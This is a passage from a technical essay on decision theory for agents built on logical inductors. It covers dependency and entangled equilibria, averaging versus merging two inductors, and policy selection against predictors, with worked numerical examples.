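which equals 3 when s is 0.005. If joint defections became more frequent, defecting would look worse than cooperating, and if they became rarer, it would look better. So there are consistent beliefs under which the two players cooperate on about 98.5 percent of days, although q is only 0.01. The weaker player in Appel's game of matching pennies reached a similar balance.

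Beliefs under which both players always mean to defect are also consistent, since a player who explores by cooperating alone gets 0. The arithmetic does not determine which of these self-fulfilling beliefs a market would adopt, which is a separate problem. It does show that the threshold of 1/3 is a condition for cooperation on days when the traders know what the players intend. The imitator in Garrabrant's argument does not make cooperation possible in this way, because it responds to a forecast that both players can read, while the agent responds to prices.

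### Different roles and shared errors

Exploring together helps in the prisoner's dilemma because both players do well by making the same move. In Chicken, one driver may need to swerve while the other goes straight. Two identical drivers with no label to tell them apart can't do this, because anything that makes one swerve makes the other swerve too. They can't use the date to take turns either, because both would apply the same rule to it.

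Identical drivers cannot take turns, but with the payoffs in the earlier Chicken table, this does not hurt them. Both swerve and get 6 each, which is more than the 4.5 they would average by taking turns. If they each got only 4 when both swerved, taking turns would be better.

A label, such as a registration number, would let one shared rule give the drivers different roles. Shared exploration, which produces cooperation in another game, could still undo this useful division of roles. Suppose driver A goes straight, driver B swerves, and both switch their moves whenever they explore. B finds that it gets 7 by going straight, because A swerves on exactly those days. B then starts going straight deliberately, and they crash. When they next explore, both swerve, and both learn to keep swerving.

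Players who share prices also share any errors that nobody has tested. Suppose one inductor in ten contains an enforcer that keeps its player from taking some good action, as in the five-and-ten problem. If two players have independently built inductors, both miss the action in 1 case out of 100, and exactly one misses it in 18. In those 18 cases, the player who misses the action can see the results of the player who takes it. The enforcer loses no money directly from those results, because its contracts concern only its own player's action, but they give other traders evidence and a designer a reason to look more closely. If the players share an inductor and a rule, both miss the action in 10 cases out of 100, and neither provides evidence that could correct the other.

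This makes errors rarer overall, since at least one player misses the action in 10 cases instead of 19. But every error affects both players. Exploration can expose some of these errors, but if the players always explore together, they never learn what happens when only one of them changes its move. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would never see the payoff of 4 that a lone defector gets. They would be badly prepared for a new opponent that explores independently of them.

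### Dependency equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium, which Appel's players reach when their beliefs are separate and independent, cannot describe cooperation between such players, because a player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that calculating the gain this way leaves out the evidence that defecting would give about the other players' actions.

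The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a concept that includes this evidence. A joint distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if, for every player, every action a that the player uses and every alternative b,

Σ p(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s | b) · u(b, s),

where s runs over the possible moves of the others. Each action is evaluated with the probabilities conditional on that same action. The condition for a correlated equilibrium has p(s | a) on both sides, because it holds the others' moves fixed.

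If both players always cooperate, the probability of defecting is zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, therefore looks for a sequence of distributions that give every outcome some probability and converge to the original distribution. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can have probability 1 − 1/r and mutual defection nearly 1/r, with a much smaller probability left for the two unequal outcomes. As r grows, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1. At every stage, a player who defects can be almost sure that the other does too, and so expects a payoff of about 1, while a player who cooperates expects about 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

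Spohn uses a similar argument to show that, in any two-player game, a pair of moves is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues extend this to any number of players and to outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as some other dependency equilibrium. In the Chicken game above, which Spohn also uses as an example, both drivers swerving is a dependency equilibrium and gives each of them 6. The most a correlated equilibrium can give both drivers is 5.25.

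Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one under Spohn's definition. (*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter treatment of the zero-probability cases under which this no longer holds.) Between mutual cooperation and mutual defection there is a family of equilibria. With Spohn's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player cooperates with some probability x. The other's probability of cooperating is then (1 + x)/2 if the player cooperates and x/2 if it defects. The difference is 1/2 for every x, which is exactly enough to make players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

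Some dependency equilibria are bad. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Spohn and colleagues find equilibria in which each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever it does. Both actions are then worth 0, so neither is better. The only general lower bound on a player's payoff is what it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which in Hi-Lo is also 0. Spohn and colleagues leave open how players would choose among the equilibria.

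### Which dependence the players actually have

Spohn's definition requires only that a suitable sequence of distributions exist. In a market with exploration, the players' rates of individual and joint exploration determine a particular sequence. *Two Notions of Best Response* connects such sequences to exploration when it defines the expected utility of an action with probability zero. It adds a tiny probability to the action, and Appel suggests thinking of the result as the expected utility of exploring that action at a rate that falls to zero.

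With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is stable only if each player expects that, if they defect, the other will defect with probability at least 1/3, which is the same threshold as for q. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium regardless of how the players explore. But if they explore independently and the traders can foresee their deliberate moves, the players will not keep cooperating.

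Spohn and colleagues describe several processes by which players might come to have dependent beliefs. In one, a variant of fictitious play, players record how often each pair of moves occurs, instead of tracking only the other player's moves, and base their conditional expectations on that record. They ask why anyone would use a partial statistic when a full one is available. If this process converges, it converges to a dependency equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to converge. In two of their other processes, the players adjust the probabilities of each player's moves separately, which can gradually erode the dependence they started with.

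A logical inductor prices sentences such as "both players defect", so it keeps joint statistics on the players' moves. It can use these to detect any dependence between the moves, but also to detect that exploratory moves are independent, so having joint statistics does not by itself favour cooperation.

Dependence can also be partial. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies the range between Nash equilibria and dependency equilibria, using a graph to specify which players' moves may depend on each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds a device that sends the players a recommended joint action. Each player then evaluates an action given both the message and the action itself, and the resulting equilibria include Spohn's dependency equilibria. Shared market prices resemble such a message, so the dependence that matters to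 an agent is whatever remains after it has read the prices.

### Entangled equilibrium

Garrabrant's 2018 post *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma* describes a different way to represent dependence between players. Each player has a probability for each of its moves and a belief about how the other players' probabilities would change if it changed its own slightly. The players are in an entangled equilibrium if none of them expects to gain from any small change to its own probabilities, given the changes it expects in the others'.

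In the post's first example, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each player believes that whenever it raises its own probability of cooperating, the other's rises by two thirds as much. If a player raises its probability by 0.03, its expected payoff falls by 0.03 from its own change and rises by 0.04 from the 0.02 increase it expects in the other's probability. The player expects this net gain of 0.01 whatever its starting probability, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. With these payoffs, the players cooperate only if each expects the other's change to be more than half as large as its own. They cooperate because each believes the other is similar, and no prediction is involved.

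In the second example, the players expect a weaker response the further apart their probabilities are, and they disagree about how quickly it weakens. This game has three entangled equilibria:

- Both players always cooperate, and each gets 2.
- Player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Their payoffs are 1 and 2.5.
- Player 1 cooperates about 71 percent of the time and player 2 never does. Their payoffs are about 0.29 and 2.41.

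The payoffs in this list were calculated for this illustration. In the last equilibrium, player 1 gets 0.29, although it could guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. It stays there because it considers only small changes, and at that point it expects player 2's response to offset the gain from cooperating slightly less. A dependency equilibrium cannot give a player less than the payoff it can guarantee itself, because players compare whole actions.

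Garrabrant calls the post sketchy and says he has not verified its argument that an entangled equilibrium always exists. Entangled equilibrium also takes each player's beliefs about the other's response as given. A shared inductor would have to learn those beliefs, and small changes in a player's probabilities are harder to observe than the player's moves.

### Whether correlation is a reason to cooperate

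The usual argument for defecting does not depend on what the players believe about each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two prisoners are held separately, and each is better off confessing (defecting) whatever the other does. On this view, a correlation between their choices is irrelevant because neither choice causes the other. A player who cooperates to get the opponent to cooperate is mistaking evidence about the opponent's choice for influence over it.

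Spohn at first put aside his idea of dependency equilibria because he doubted that it made sense. He concedes that they "seem to be causal nonsense", since there would be a causal loop if Ann's choice depended on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He answers that two events can be correlated because of a common cause. People act on their beliefs and desires, which a shared history can shape in both players. Spohn and colleagues give the example of the two criminals in the original story, who had a long career together before the police put them in separate cells.

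Causal decision theorists reply by treating a choice as an intervention that cuts the action off from whatever would otherwise have caused it. If Ann treats her choice this way, the shared history no longer links it to Bob's. Spohn and colleagues reject this step because it leaves out the mental state that produces the choice. In their more detailed model, though, the rules of rationality fix what a player does in each mental state, and players are in equilibrium if they would be content with their part in the overall pattern. A critic can accept that as an account of stable patterns and still deny that it gives Ann a reason to cooperate when she could defect.

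When two programs share an inductor, the common cause of their actions is easier to identify. It consists of the prices, the code and any shared source of exploration. If all three are the same and the programs receive the same input, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Someone who writes the code for both players should therefore make them cooperate. Someone who can alter only one of them would get 4 instead of 3 by making it defect, and for that person the causal argument is correct. The disagreement is about which of these positions the program is in when it compares its actions.

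Similarity alone does not determine what the programs will do. Some philosophers appeal to a "mirror principle", which says that two people in the same situation act in the same way. They argue that only joint cooperation and joint defection are then possible, so the players should choose the better one. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because two players who both defect also satisfy the principle. Two copies of an inductor-based agent that never explores could defect forever if an enforcer keeps the price low on the claim that cooperating leads to a good result.

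The players may also be wrong about being linked, since two agents' belief in a dependence does not create one. In a discussion of *Conditions for superrationality motivated cooperation*, one participant imagines that Alice cooperates because she believes her decision and Bob's are logically dependent, but Bob would cooperate whatever she did. Her belief is false, and she would do better to defect.

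Exploration gives an agent some protection against Alice's mistake. If Bob cooperates on the days when Alice explores by defecting, she gets 4, traders who bet on a dependence between their moves lose money, and the market lowers its estimate of q. But exploration can also make two players who really are similar give up on cooperation. If they explore independently, the market correctly learns that their exploratory moves are unrelated. On days when it can predict their deliberate moves, it has no data about what would happen if both deliberately chose differently.

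## Combining the beliefs of two agents

Agents with separate inductors may disagree because their lists of traders are in different orders, because they have seen different proofs, or because one has had far more computing time. If they want a single set of beliefs, they can combine either their prices or the traders that set the prices.

### Averaging two inductors

The simplest method is to average, so that prices of 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.6. Eisenstat asked whether an average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant proved that it need not be, in a short post called *the set of logical inductors is not convex*. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

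The proof starts with any inductor P over Peano arithmetic. For each day n, let φ_n be the sentence "P's price for φ_n on day n is below 0.5". As with the self-referential sentence that had a threshold of 0.8, P's price for φ_n tends to the threshold, here 0.5, and no efficient trader can determine which side of it the price is on.

A program with more time can run P to find out whether φ_n is true. Let f(n) be the time this takes. Garrabrant builds another inductor, P′, in the usual way, except that its traders may run for any time polynomial in f(n). These traders include all the usual ones, so P′ also satisfies the ordinary criterion. They also include traders that calculate whether φ_n is true, so P′'s price for φ_n tends to 1 when φ_n is true and to 0 when it is false.

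The average of the two prices is therefore about 0.75 for a true φ_n and about 0.25 for a false one. A trader can profit from this without running P. It buys a share when the price is near 0.75 or sells one when the price is near 0.25, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and repeats. Each round eventually brings about 25 cents, and the trader never has more than one bet open. Its gains grow without limit while its risk stays bounded, so the averaged market is not a logical inductor.

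Unequal weights don't stop the trader from profiting. If P′ gets weight w, the prices are about (1 + w)/2 and (1 − w)/2, and the trader earns (1 − w)/2 per round indefinitely, which is 5 cents per round when w is 0.9.

The averaged market is closer to the truth about φ_n than P is, since its price is off by 0.25 instead of 0.5. Its prices also still converge to a consistent probability distribution. But it loses calibration, because all the sentences it prices near 75 percent in this sequence are true. The averaged prices reveal the information in P′'s prices without fully incorporating it.

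A gap in strength like the one between P and P′ can arise because one agent has thought for longer. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves that reading an ordinary inductor only on days 2^(2^n) gives an inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. Day 4 of the stronger inductor is day 65,536 of the ordinary one, and day 5 is about day 4.3 billion. When extra thinking time is the only difference between two agents, the one that has thought for less time would do better to adopt the other's prices than to average them with its own.

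A reader of Garrabrant's proof asked whether averages would be safe if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices. Sharing prices would at least rule out this counterexample. If P′ priced φ_n near 1 while P priced it near 0.5, a trader in P's market could buy φ_n and profit, so the gap could not last. Nobody in the discussion proved the general claim.

The limiting prices that inductors approach over time do not form a convex set either. Every inductor is a program, so there are no more inductors, and therefore no more limits, than whole numbers. But two different limits have a different weighted average for every real number between 0 and 1, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Some of these averages are therefore not the limit of any inductor. This argument does not show whether every average with a computable weight is such a limit, and those are the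 only weights that two programs could use.

### Side effects and track records

Averaging can also create a dependence that neither agent believed in, which can affect agents that choose by conditional prices. Suppose two agents are about to play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. One expects each player to cooperate with probability 0.9, the other expects 0.1, and both consider the players' moves independent. Their averaged prices are 0.41 for joint cooperation, 0.41 for joint defection and 0.09 for each unequal outcome. Under these prices, the probability that one player cooperates is 0.82 if the other cooperates and 0.18 if the other defects. The difference of 0.64 is well above the threshold of 1/3, so an agent that used the averaged prices would cooperate.

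This dependence makes sense for someone who doesn't know which forecast is right, since one player's cooperation is evidence for the optimistic forecast. But it should disappear as it becomes clear from the record which forecaster was better, and an average with fixed weights doesn't take the record into account.

A market gives more weight to the better forecaster over time, because wealth moves to that agent. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of its wealth that maximizes its wealth's expected growth rate, according to its own probabilities. When all participants bet this way, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. Log loss is the sum of −ln(p) over all bets, where p is the probability given to what actually happened. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that the market's log loss exceeds that of its best participant by at most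 ln(1/w), where w is that participant's starting share of the wealth.

If P and P′ each entered such a market with half the wealth, the market would give the correct answers about φ_n probabilities of roughly 0.75, 0.83, 0.90, 0.94 and so on. Its total loss would never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The fixed average loses about 0.29 on every sentence. (This calculation is an illustration. It treats P′ as always right and assumes that each bet settles before the next.)

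The bound compares the market only with its best single participant. If P′ is better at arithmetic and P is better at predicting opponents, one sum of money for each inductor cannot reflect both strengths. To reflect both, individual traders would have to compete with each other.

### Disagreement about correlation

Some of the hardest beliefs to combine are about how strongly one agent's action is evidence about another's. Martín Soto argues that these beliefs depend on the heuristics an agent has learned for predicting mathematics, and that they are subjective in a way that beliefs about theorems are not.

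In his example, agents A and B are jointly deciding whether to take an action that directly lowers their utility slightly, and they want a third agent, C, to help them. A thinks that C will help with probability 0.9 if they take the action and 0.3 if they don't. B thinks the link between the action and C's help is weak. Suppose B's probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, the action directly lowers their utility by 1, and C's help raises it by 3. A then expects a net gain of 0.80 from the action, and B expects a net loss of 0.85. If they average their probabilities, they expect a net loss of 0.025, so giving A slightly more weight would reverse the decision.

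More data will not fully settle the disagreement. If A and B take the action, they may learn what C does, but never what C would have done otherwise, so the belief about the action not taken is never checked, just as in the untaken-action problem. In Soto's view there is no mathematical fact about this to learn, because all the agents are programs, and a program that outputs one action could not have output another on the same input.

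People can answer questions about impossible situations. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false and replies that there would be non-modular elliptic curves. They say a good reasoner should give sensible answers to such questions, but that it is unclear how well their own algorithm does this.

Soto's explanation is that a reasoner doesn't know in advance which possibility will turn out to be real, so it applies the same heuristics to all of them. It gets mathematical feedback to correct those heuristics only from the possibilities that turn out to be real. Two reasoners can therefore agree on everything they can check and still disagree about the rest.

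Two agents that both want to cooperate can repeatedly fail to do so. Suppose Alice considers making a commitment that would help both her and Bob. Her heuristics suggest that Bob would react badly, so she does not make it. Bob's heuristics suggest that he would have reciprocated. Because Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested, neither agent learns anything, and the same thing can happen next time. Talking may not help. If Alice's program outputs "If you say coconut, I will Cooperate", Bob learns for certain that it outputs this sentence, but he still has to use his own heuristics to judge what the program would do if he said "coconut".

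Exploration would test some of these predictions, though it can also disturb cooperation that already works. Soto is mildly optimistic about coordination even without exploration, because some conditional beliefs, such as that a near copy of an agent will act as the agent does, get so much support from checkable cases that most good reasoners should share them. He sees about a 20 percent chance that superintelligences that only want to coordinate would fail because their conditional beliefs differ. However, the number of ways programs can interact may grow much faster than the number of observations, which would leave a growing share of conditional beliefs untested.

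Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) considers agents who can investigate their correlation instead. Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a cheap test reveals whether their choices are strongly linked. If the link is strong, paying raises the probability that the other pays by 0.5, for an expected net gain of 50 cents. If it is weak, paying raises that probability by only 0.1, for an expected net loss of 70 cents. Alice gives the strong link a probability of 0.1, and Bob gives it 0.5. Both do well to run the test and pay only if the link is strong. Before the cost of the test, this plan has an expected value of 5 cents for Alice and 25 cents for Bob.

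Alice and Bob can do better by betting on their disagreement. If Alice pays only when the link is strong and Bob pays only when it is weak, a calculation from the same figures shows that Alice's expected gain rises to 17 cents and Bob's stays at 25. Combining their beliefs beforehand would remove this opportunity, but Finnveden notes that people who bet on wrong beliefs tend to lose their money.

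The test might reveal an ordinary fact, such as whether Bob runs an algorithm similar to Alice's. Finnveden also allows that it might reveal what Alice would conclude about the link after full reflection. Soto's argument is a problem for this second kind of test, because Alice and Bob could each reflect fully and reach different conclusions.

### Merging the traders

Soto proposes that agents who disagree about a correlation should combine their heuristics instead of their probabilities. In a logical inductor, the traders serve as the heuristics.

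More generally, methods that combine opinions using only people's degrees of belief ignore the evidence behind those beliefs, as Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and each makes an observation that raises the figure to 75 percent. If the observations are independent, together they support 90 percent. If both people saw the same thing, the combined figure should be 75 percent. Averaging gives 75 percent in both cases.

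Soto's less computationally demanding method is to run each inductor separately, select the traders that have done best in each, and add up their bets. This reuses work that both agents have already done. Its weakness is that a trader's profits depend on its competitors, so one may have done well only because the others in its market were worse.

Profits can be a misleading measure of a trader's accuracy, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that sentences of some kind are true 80 percent of the time, and that equally wealthy traders bet on them as in the earlier toy market. In one market, a trader who says 60 percent faces a rival who says 30. The price is 0.45, and the better trader gains 0.0525 per bet on average. In another market, a trader who correctly says 80 percent faces a rival who says 75. The price is 0.775, and the correct trader gains only 0.000625 per bet on average. The trader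 who says 60 percent therefore earns 84 times as much as the one who is right. If these two met in one market with equal wealth, the price would be 0.70 and the correct trader would gain an average of 0.01 per bet at the other's expense.

Selection also removes the guarantee against exploitation, since a trader left out of the sum may be able to exploit the resulting prices. Soto expects the loss to be smaller when the two inductors have specialised in largely unrelated parts of logic.

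His more thorough method is to run a single inductor with all the traders from both agents, starting each trader with the average of its two initial stakes. This inductor receives every observation that either agent has made, and the traders compete from the beginning. This method takes far more computation, because the agents must repeat all their learning in a larger market.

This merged market, unlike the average, is a logical inductor. The existence proof works for any deductive process, including one that lists both agents' observations, and requires only that every trader starts with some wealth and that the total is finite. For P and P′, the merged market would contain the stronger traders and price φ_n correctly, but computing it would take roughly as long as computing P′.

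Inductors built by the 2016 algorithm all list every efficient trader, so merging two of them changes only the starting wealth and the observations. Each trader starts with at least half of the larger of its two original stakes. If its wealth grows by 20 percent per bet, it can recover from losing half in four bets. Some inductors may have no list of traders, but their prices always match those of a market that contains every efficient trader plus one extra trader who takes the other side of the efficient traders' bets. The merged market's beliefs then depend partly on how much wealth the extra trader gets.

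An enforcer keeps half its stake too. In the earlier toy version of the five-and-ten problem, an enforcer with 99 percent of the wealth made the agent take the 5. If that agent is merged with a second whose market contains only traders who value the 10 correctly, such traders hold 50.5 percent of the merged wealth. The price is then 0.505, just above the 0.5 that the 5 is worth, so both agents take the 10. But if enforcers held a tenth of the second market, the merged price would be 0.455 and both agents would take the 5, although the second agent alone would take the 10.

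Merging therefore gives A and B one estimate of their correlation with C, but it doesn't check that estimate. They have to trust that traders who did well on questions with known answers will also do well on this one. Soto thinks this is probably hard to do in practice but the best that agents can hope for in principle.

He also warns that the agents can learn too much. If A and B find out what C does, their own action is no longer evidence about it, so they lose their reason for taking that action. Pooling observations makes this more likely, because each agent gains the other's knowledge. The agents also cannot always keep the useful heuristics and leave out the unwanted facts. A trader may be good at judging two possibilities only because it learned from data that also showed one of them to be false. There must be some inductor that starts with the right heuristic and without the fact,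 but the agents could find it only if they already knew what they were looking for. Policy selection, in which an agent deliberately decides from an earlier set of beliefs, has the same problem.

One commenter suggests that the agents create a correlation instead of estimating one. If A and C both base their actions partly on the output of another program, that program coordinates them. It can still do so after A has learned what C does, because the relevant uncertainty is the program's own. The scheme works only if both agents use the same program.

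Another commenter, who also saw a resemblance to Oesterheld's decision markets, asked Soto for a worked example of a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the players are similar but not identical and disagree about whether their choices are linked. Soto replied that he had chosen a simpler case, in which two agents ask the same question about a third. The twins ask different questions, since A wants to know how likely B is to cooperate if A does, and B wants to know how likely A is to cooperate if B does, but they could still share their heuristics.

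The twins may act differently even if they agree completely. Suppose their merged prices are 0.5 for joint cooperation, 0.4 for cooperation by A alone, 0 for cooperation by B alone and 0.1 for joint defection. The probability that B cooperates is 0 if A defects and 0.56 if A cooperates. The probability that A cooperates is 0.8 if B defects and 1 if B cooperates. Only the first increase exceeds 1/3, so A would cooperate and B would defect.

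## Deciding from an earlier set of beliefs

When Garrabrant's agent faces a predictor that shares its beliefs, it takes the 10 because it can already read the day's forecast. If the agent chose a rule before the forecast existed, the rule could affect the forecast. In policy selection, the agent uses a logical inductor's prices from an early day to choose a rule for responding to the prices of a later day. *Predictable Exploration* sketched the idea, and Demski worked it out a little later in 2017.

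### Choosing the policy first

To make decision n, the agent runs its inductor only up to an early day f(n), where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. It then uses that day's prices to compare a finite set of policies. A policy is a program that takes the price list of day n and returns an action. One policy might be "always take the 5", and another "take the action with the higher expected utility at the day's prices". The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, runs the inductor on to day n, and takes the action the policy returns. On a small share of decisions, it explores by picking a policy at random.

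In the Newcomb-like problem, the agent's utility rises with the day-n price of "A_n = 5". The agent picks its policy on day f(n), before that price exists, and the price will depend on which policy it picks. By day n, the traders can repeat the early calculation and find out which policy that was. If it was "always take the 5", they bid the price of "A_n = 5" up to about 1, and the agent gets 0.105. If it was "always take the 10", the price falls to about 0, and the agent gets 0.010. A policy of maximising expected utility at the day-n prices also leads the agent to take the 10, so it yields 0.010 too. At the day-f(n) prices, always taking the 5 therefore has the highest expected utility.

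The early market can learn these values because traders on day f(n) cannot foresee which policy the agent will pick when it explores, but by day n they can. An exploratory choice of "always take the 5" therefore now comes with a forecast near 1. When the agent explored single actions, an exploratory 5 earned only 0.006. The method requires f to grow slowly enough for the day-n traders to redo the early calculation within their time limit.

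On day n, the agent can see that taking the 10 at a price near 1 would yield 0.110. It takes the 5 anyway, because it follows its policy without reconsidering the choice.

Demski adds two technical conditions. First, the early market evaluates each policy for an unspecified decision x with the same early day as decision n, because it may not yet trade sentences that mention n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, day 20 is the early day for every decision from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy can check which of these decisions it faces. Second, the set of policies must grow slowly. If it grows too fast, the agent will tend to pick policies that the market has overestimated, and traders will not have time to identify the top-rated policies and bet against them.

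Most useful policies are short programs that rely on the later prices for the difficult reasoning. An agent that decides using the early market has reason to choose such policies because, as Garrabrant and colleagues proved, an inductor's current prices generally imply that its later prices will be more accurate.

### A bit the predictor cannot see

Garrabrant's second obstacle for inductor-based agents is a problem in which the agent knows something that its predictor does not. They have separate inductors, with prices P_n and Q_n. Each day a random bit b_n is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns the bit by day n. The predictor is far more powerful and knows what the agent would do after seeing either value, but it learns the bit itself only much later. The agent's utility is

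U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the agent is therefore paid according to what the predictor thinks it would have done if the bit had been 0.

If the agent sees a 0, the forecast term vanishes, so the 10 is worth 0.010 and the 5 is worth 0.005. If it sees a 1, its action has no effect on what it would have done with a 0, so the 10 is again better by 0.005. The agent always takes the 10, and the predictor knows this. The table compares all four policies, ignoring exploration.

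| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the 10 if b = 0, the 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

In the Newcomb-like problem, the agent learned to take the 5 because the predictor foresaw exploration. Such a predictor is not enough here, because the agent can raise the forecast only on days when the bit is 0, and on those days the forecast adds nothing to its reward.

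Garrabrant considers the problem contrived but important. Someone who has no secret may still want to act as if they might have one, despite some social drawbacks, so that their behaviour gives nothing away when they do have one, and much of poker involves this kind of concealment.

Policy selection solves the hidden-bit problem if the early market's estimates are good. Before day n, the agent still regards the bit as a fair coin toss, so it uses the early market's estimates to compare the averages in the last column and picks the policy worth 0.0575.

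### Why an inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could solve the hidden-bit problem without an early market by using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under this theory, the agent evaluates choices by its prior, meaning its probabilities before it observed anything. It would choose its responses using a prior that gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

Dai's first version chooses the response to each observation separately. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent presses a red or green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased, but it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other press is red is above 2/3, it presses red. Dai's later version chooses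 the whole policy at once and presses green twice. Policy selection also compares whole policies.

A Bayesian can return to its prior because learning a fact only rules out the possibilities in which the fact is false, and undoing the update puts them back. An inductor's prices change because proofs arrive and wealth moves between traders, and no single proposition sums up what it has learned. Because its day 1 prices can be almost anything, a policy chosen from them would be close to arbitrary, and Demski and colleagues call the "prior" of such an agent terrible.

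*Universal Inductors* proposed another way to supply a prior. A universal inductor has a consistent probability distribution every day but is given no theorems. Conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic gives beliefs about arithmetic, so it seemed that an agent could go back to the beliefs it had before conditioning. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, but the agent needs uncertainty about the outputs of computations. A short program produces all the digits of π, while a string that matches π for many digits and then differs takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor that is given enough digits therefore predicts the later ones correctly, even if it has no information that they come from arithmetic.

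*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces the prior with a sequence of problems. The agent tracks the average payoff that each of a finite set of strategies would have earned on the sequence so far, and switches when another strategy is ahead by more than a fixed margin. In the hidden-bit problem, the best policy would average 0.0575 over all days. But if the sequence contained only days when the bit was 0, that policy would average 0.005, while always taking the 10 would average 0.010. The choice of sequence is as arbitrary as the choice of a prior, and the method assumes that the agent can already work out what other strategies would have earned.

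### Counterlogical mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, the agent only loses $10 by paying.

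Counterlogical mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega might ask for $10 if the trillionth digit of π is even and, if it is odd, reward an agent that would have paid. One of these cases is mathematically impossible, although the agent may not know which.

It can be unclear what Omega is predicting. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. An inductor's traders may calculate π in many ways, some of them very hard to recognize, and the answer could depend on which of these calculations Omega imagines coming out differently. Two agents that behave alike in reality could then get different rewards.

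A variant of the problem avoids having to imagine that a false mathematical statement is true. At first, nobody has time to compute anything about the digit's parity. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. Committing to pay is worth $4.50 on average. An agent that selects its policy before it can compute the digit will pay in both versions.

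*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers how long an agent should keep paying. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for $100, always because of the same digit. An agent that pays every time will have paid $10,000 after a hundred weeks, for the sake of a case that could never have happened. Under the usual assumptions, an agent that follows updateless decision theory keeps paying forever. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, similarly argues that demanding consistency over time can conflict with learning.

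An agent that uses policy selection eventually starts refusing, because the early day whose beliefs it uses also moves forward. If the market has determined the digit by day 20 and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent refuses from decision 1,048,576 onwards, when that early day reaches 20.

### How early the choice should be

Deciding from an earlier day's beliefs keeps the agent ignorant of more facts, but the prices it uses are less accurate. In the toy five-and-ten market, an enforcer with 99 percent of the wealth lost control after about 700 days of exploration. Suppose that choosing a policy also requires a market at least 700 days old, and that decision n involves a digit the market works out by day √n. Three choices of f give the following results, calculated for this illustration.

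| Early day f(n) | First decision with a 700-day-old market | Digit still unknown on the early day? |
|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 1,400 | No |
| Cube root of n | 343,000,000 | Yes |
| Base-2 logarithm of n | 2^700, which has 211 digits | Yes |

For the hidden-bit problem, day n/2 would be early enough, since the bit arrives on day n. Other problems need an earlier choice. If a predictor can run its inductor only to day g(n), the agent must choose well before g(n), so that the predictor can work out which policy won. Against a predictor that fills the opaque box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the early market would choose to one-box just over 95 percent of the time. With the usual Newcomb payoffs, the occasional two-boxing adds almost $50 to the agent's average winnings.

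A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why deciding from earlier beliefs is harder for agents that reason by proof. Such an agent would need to stop reasoning early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to know that the predictor's proofs are sound, and there is probably no point that meets both conditions. An early market, by contrast, can learn to trust a stronger predictor without proving that it is sound.

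In another of Demski's cases, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent worse off than not planting, but better off than not existing. The agent will choose to plant only if the early market's prices do not yet reflect the fact that it exists. Axioms about the agent or early sensory data could bring that fact into the prices too soon.

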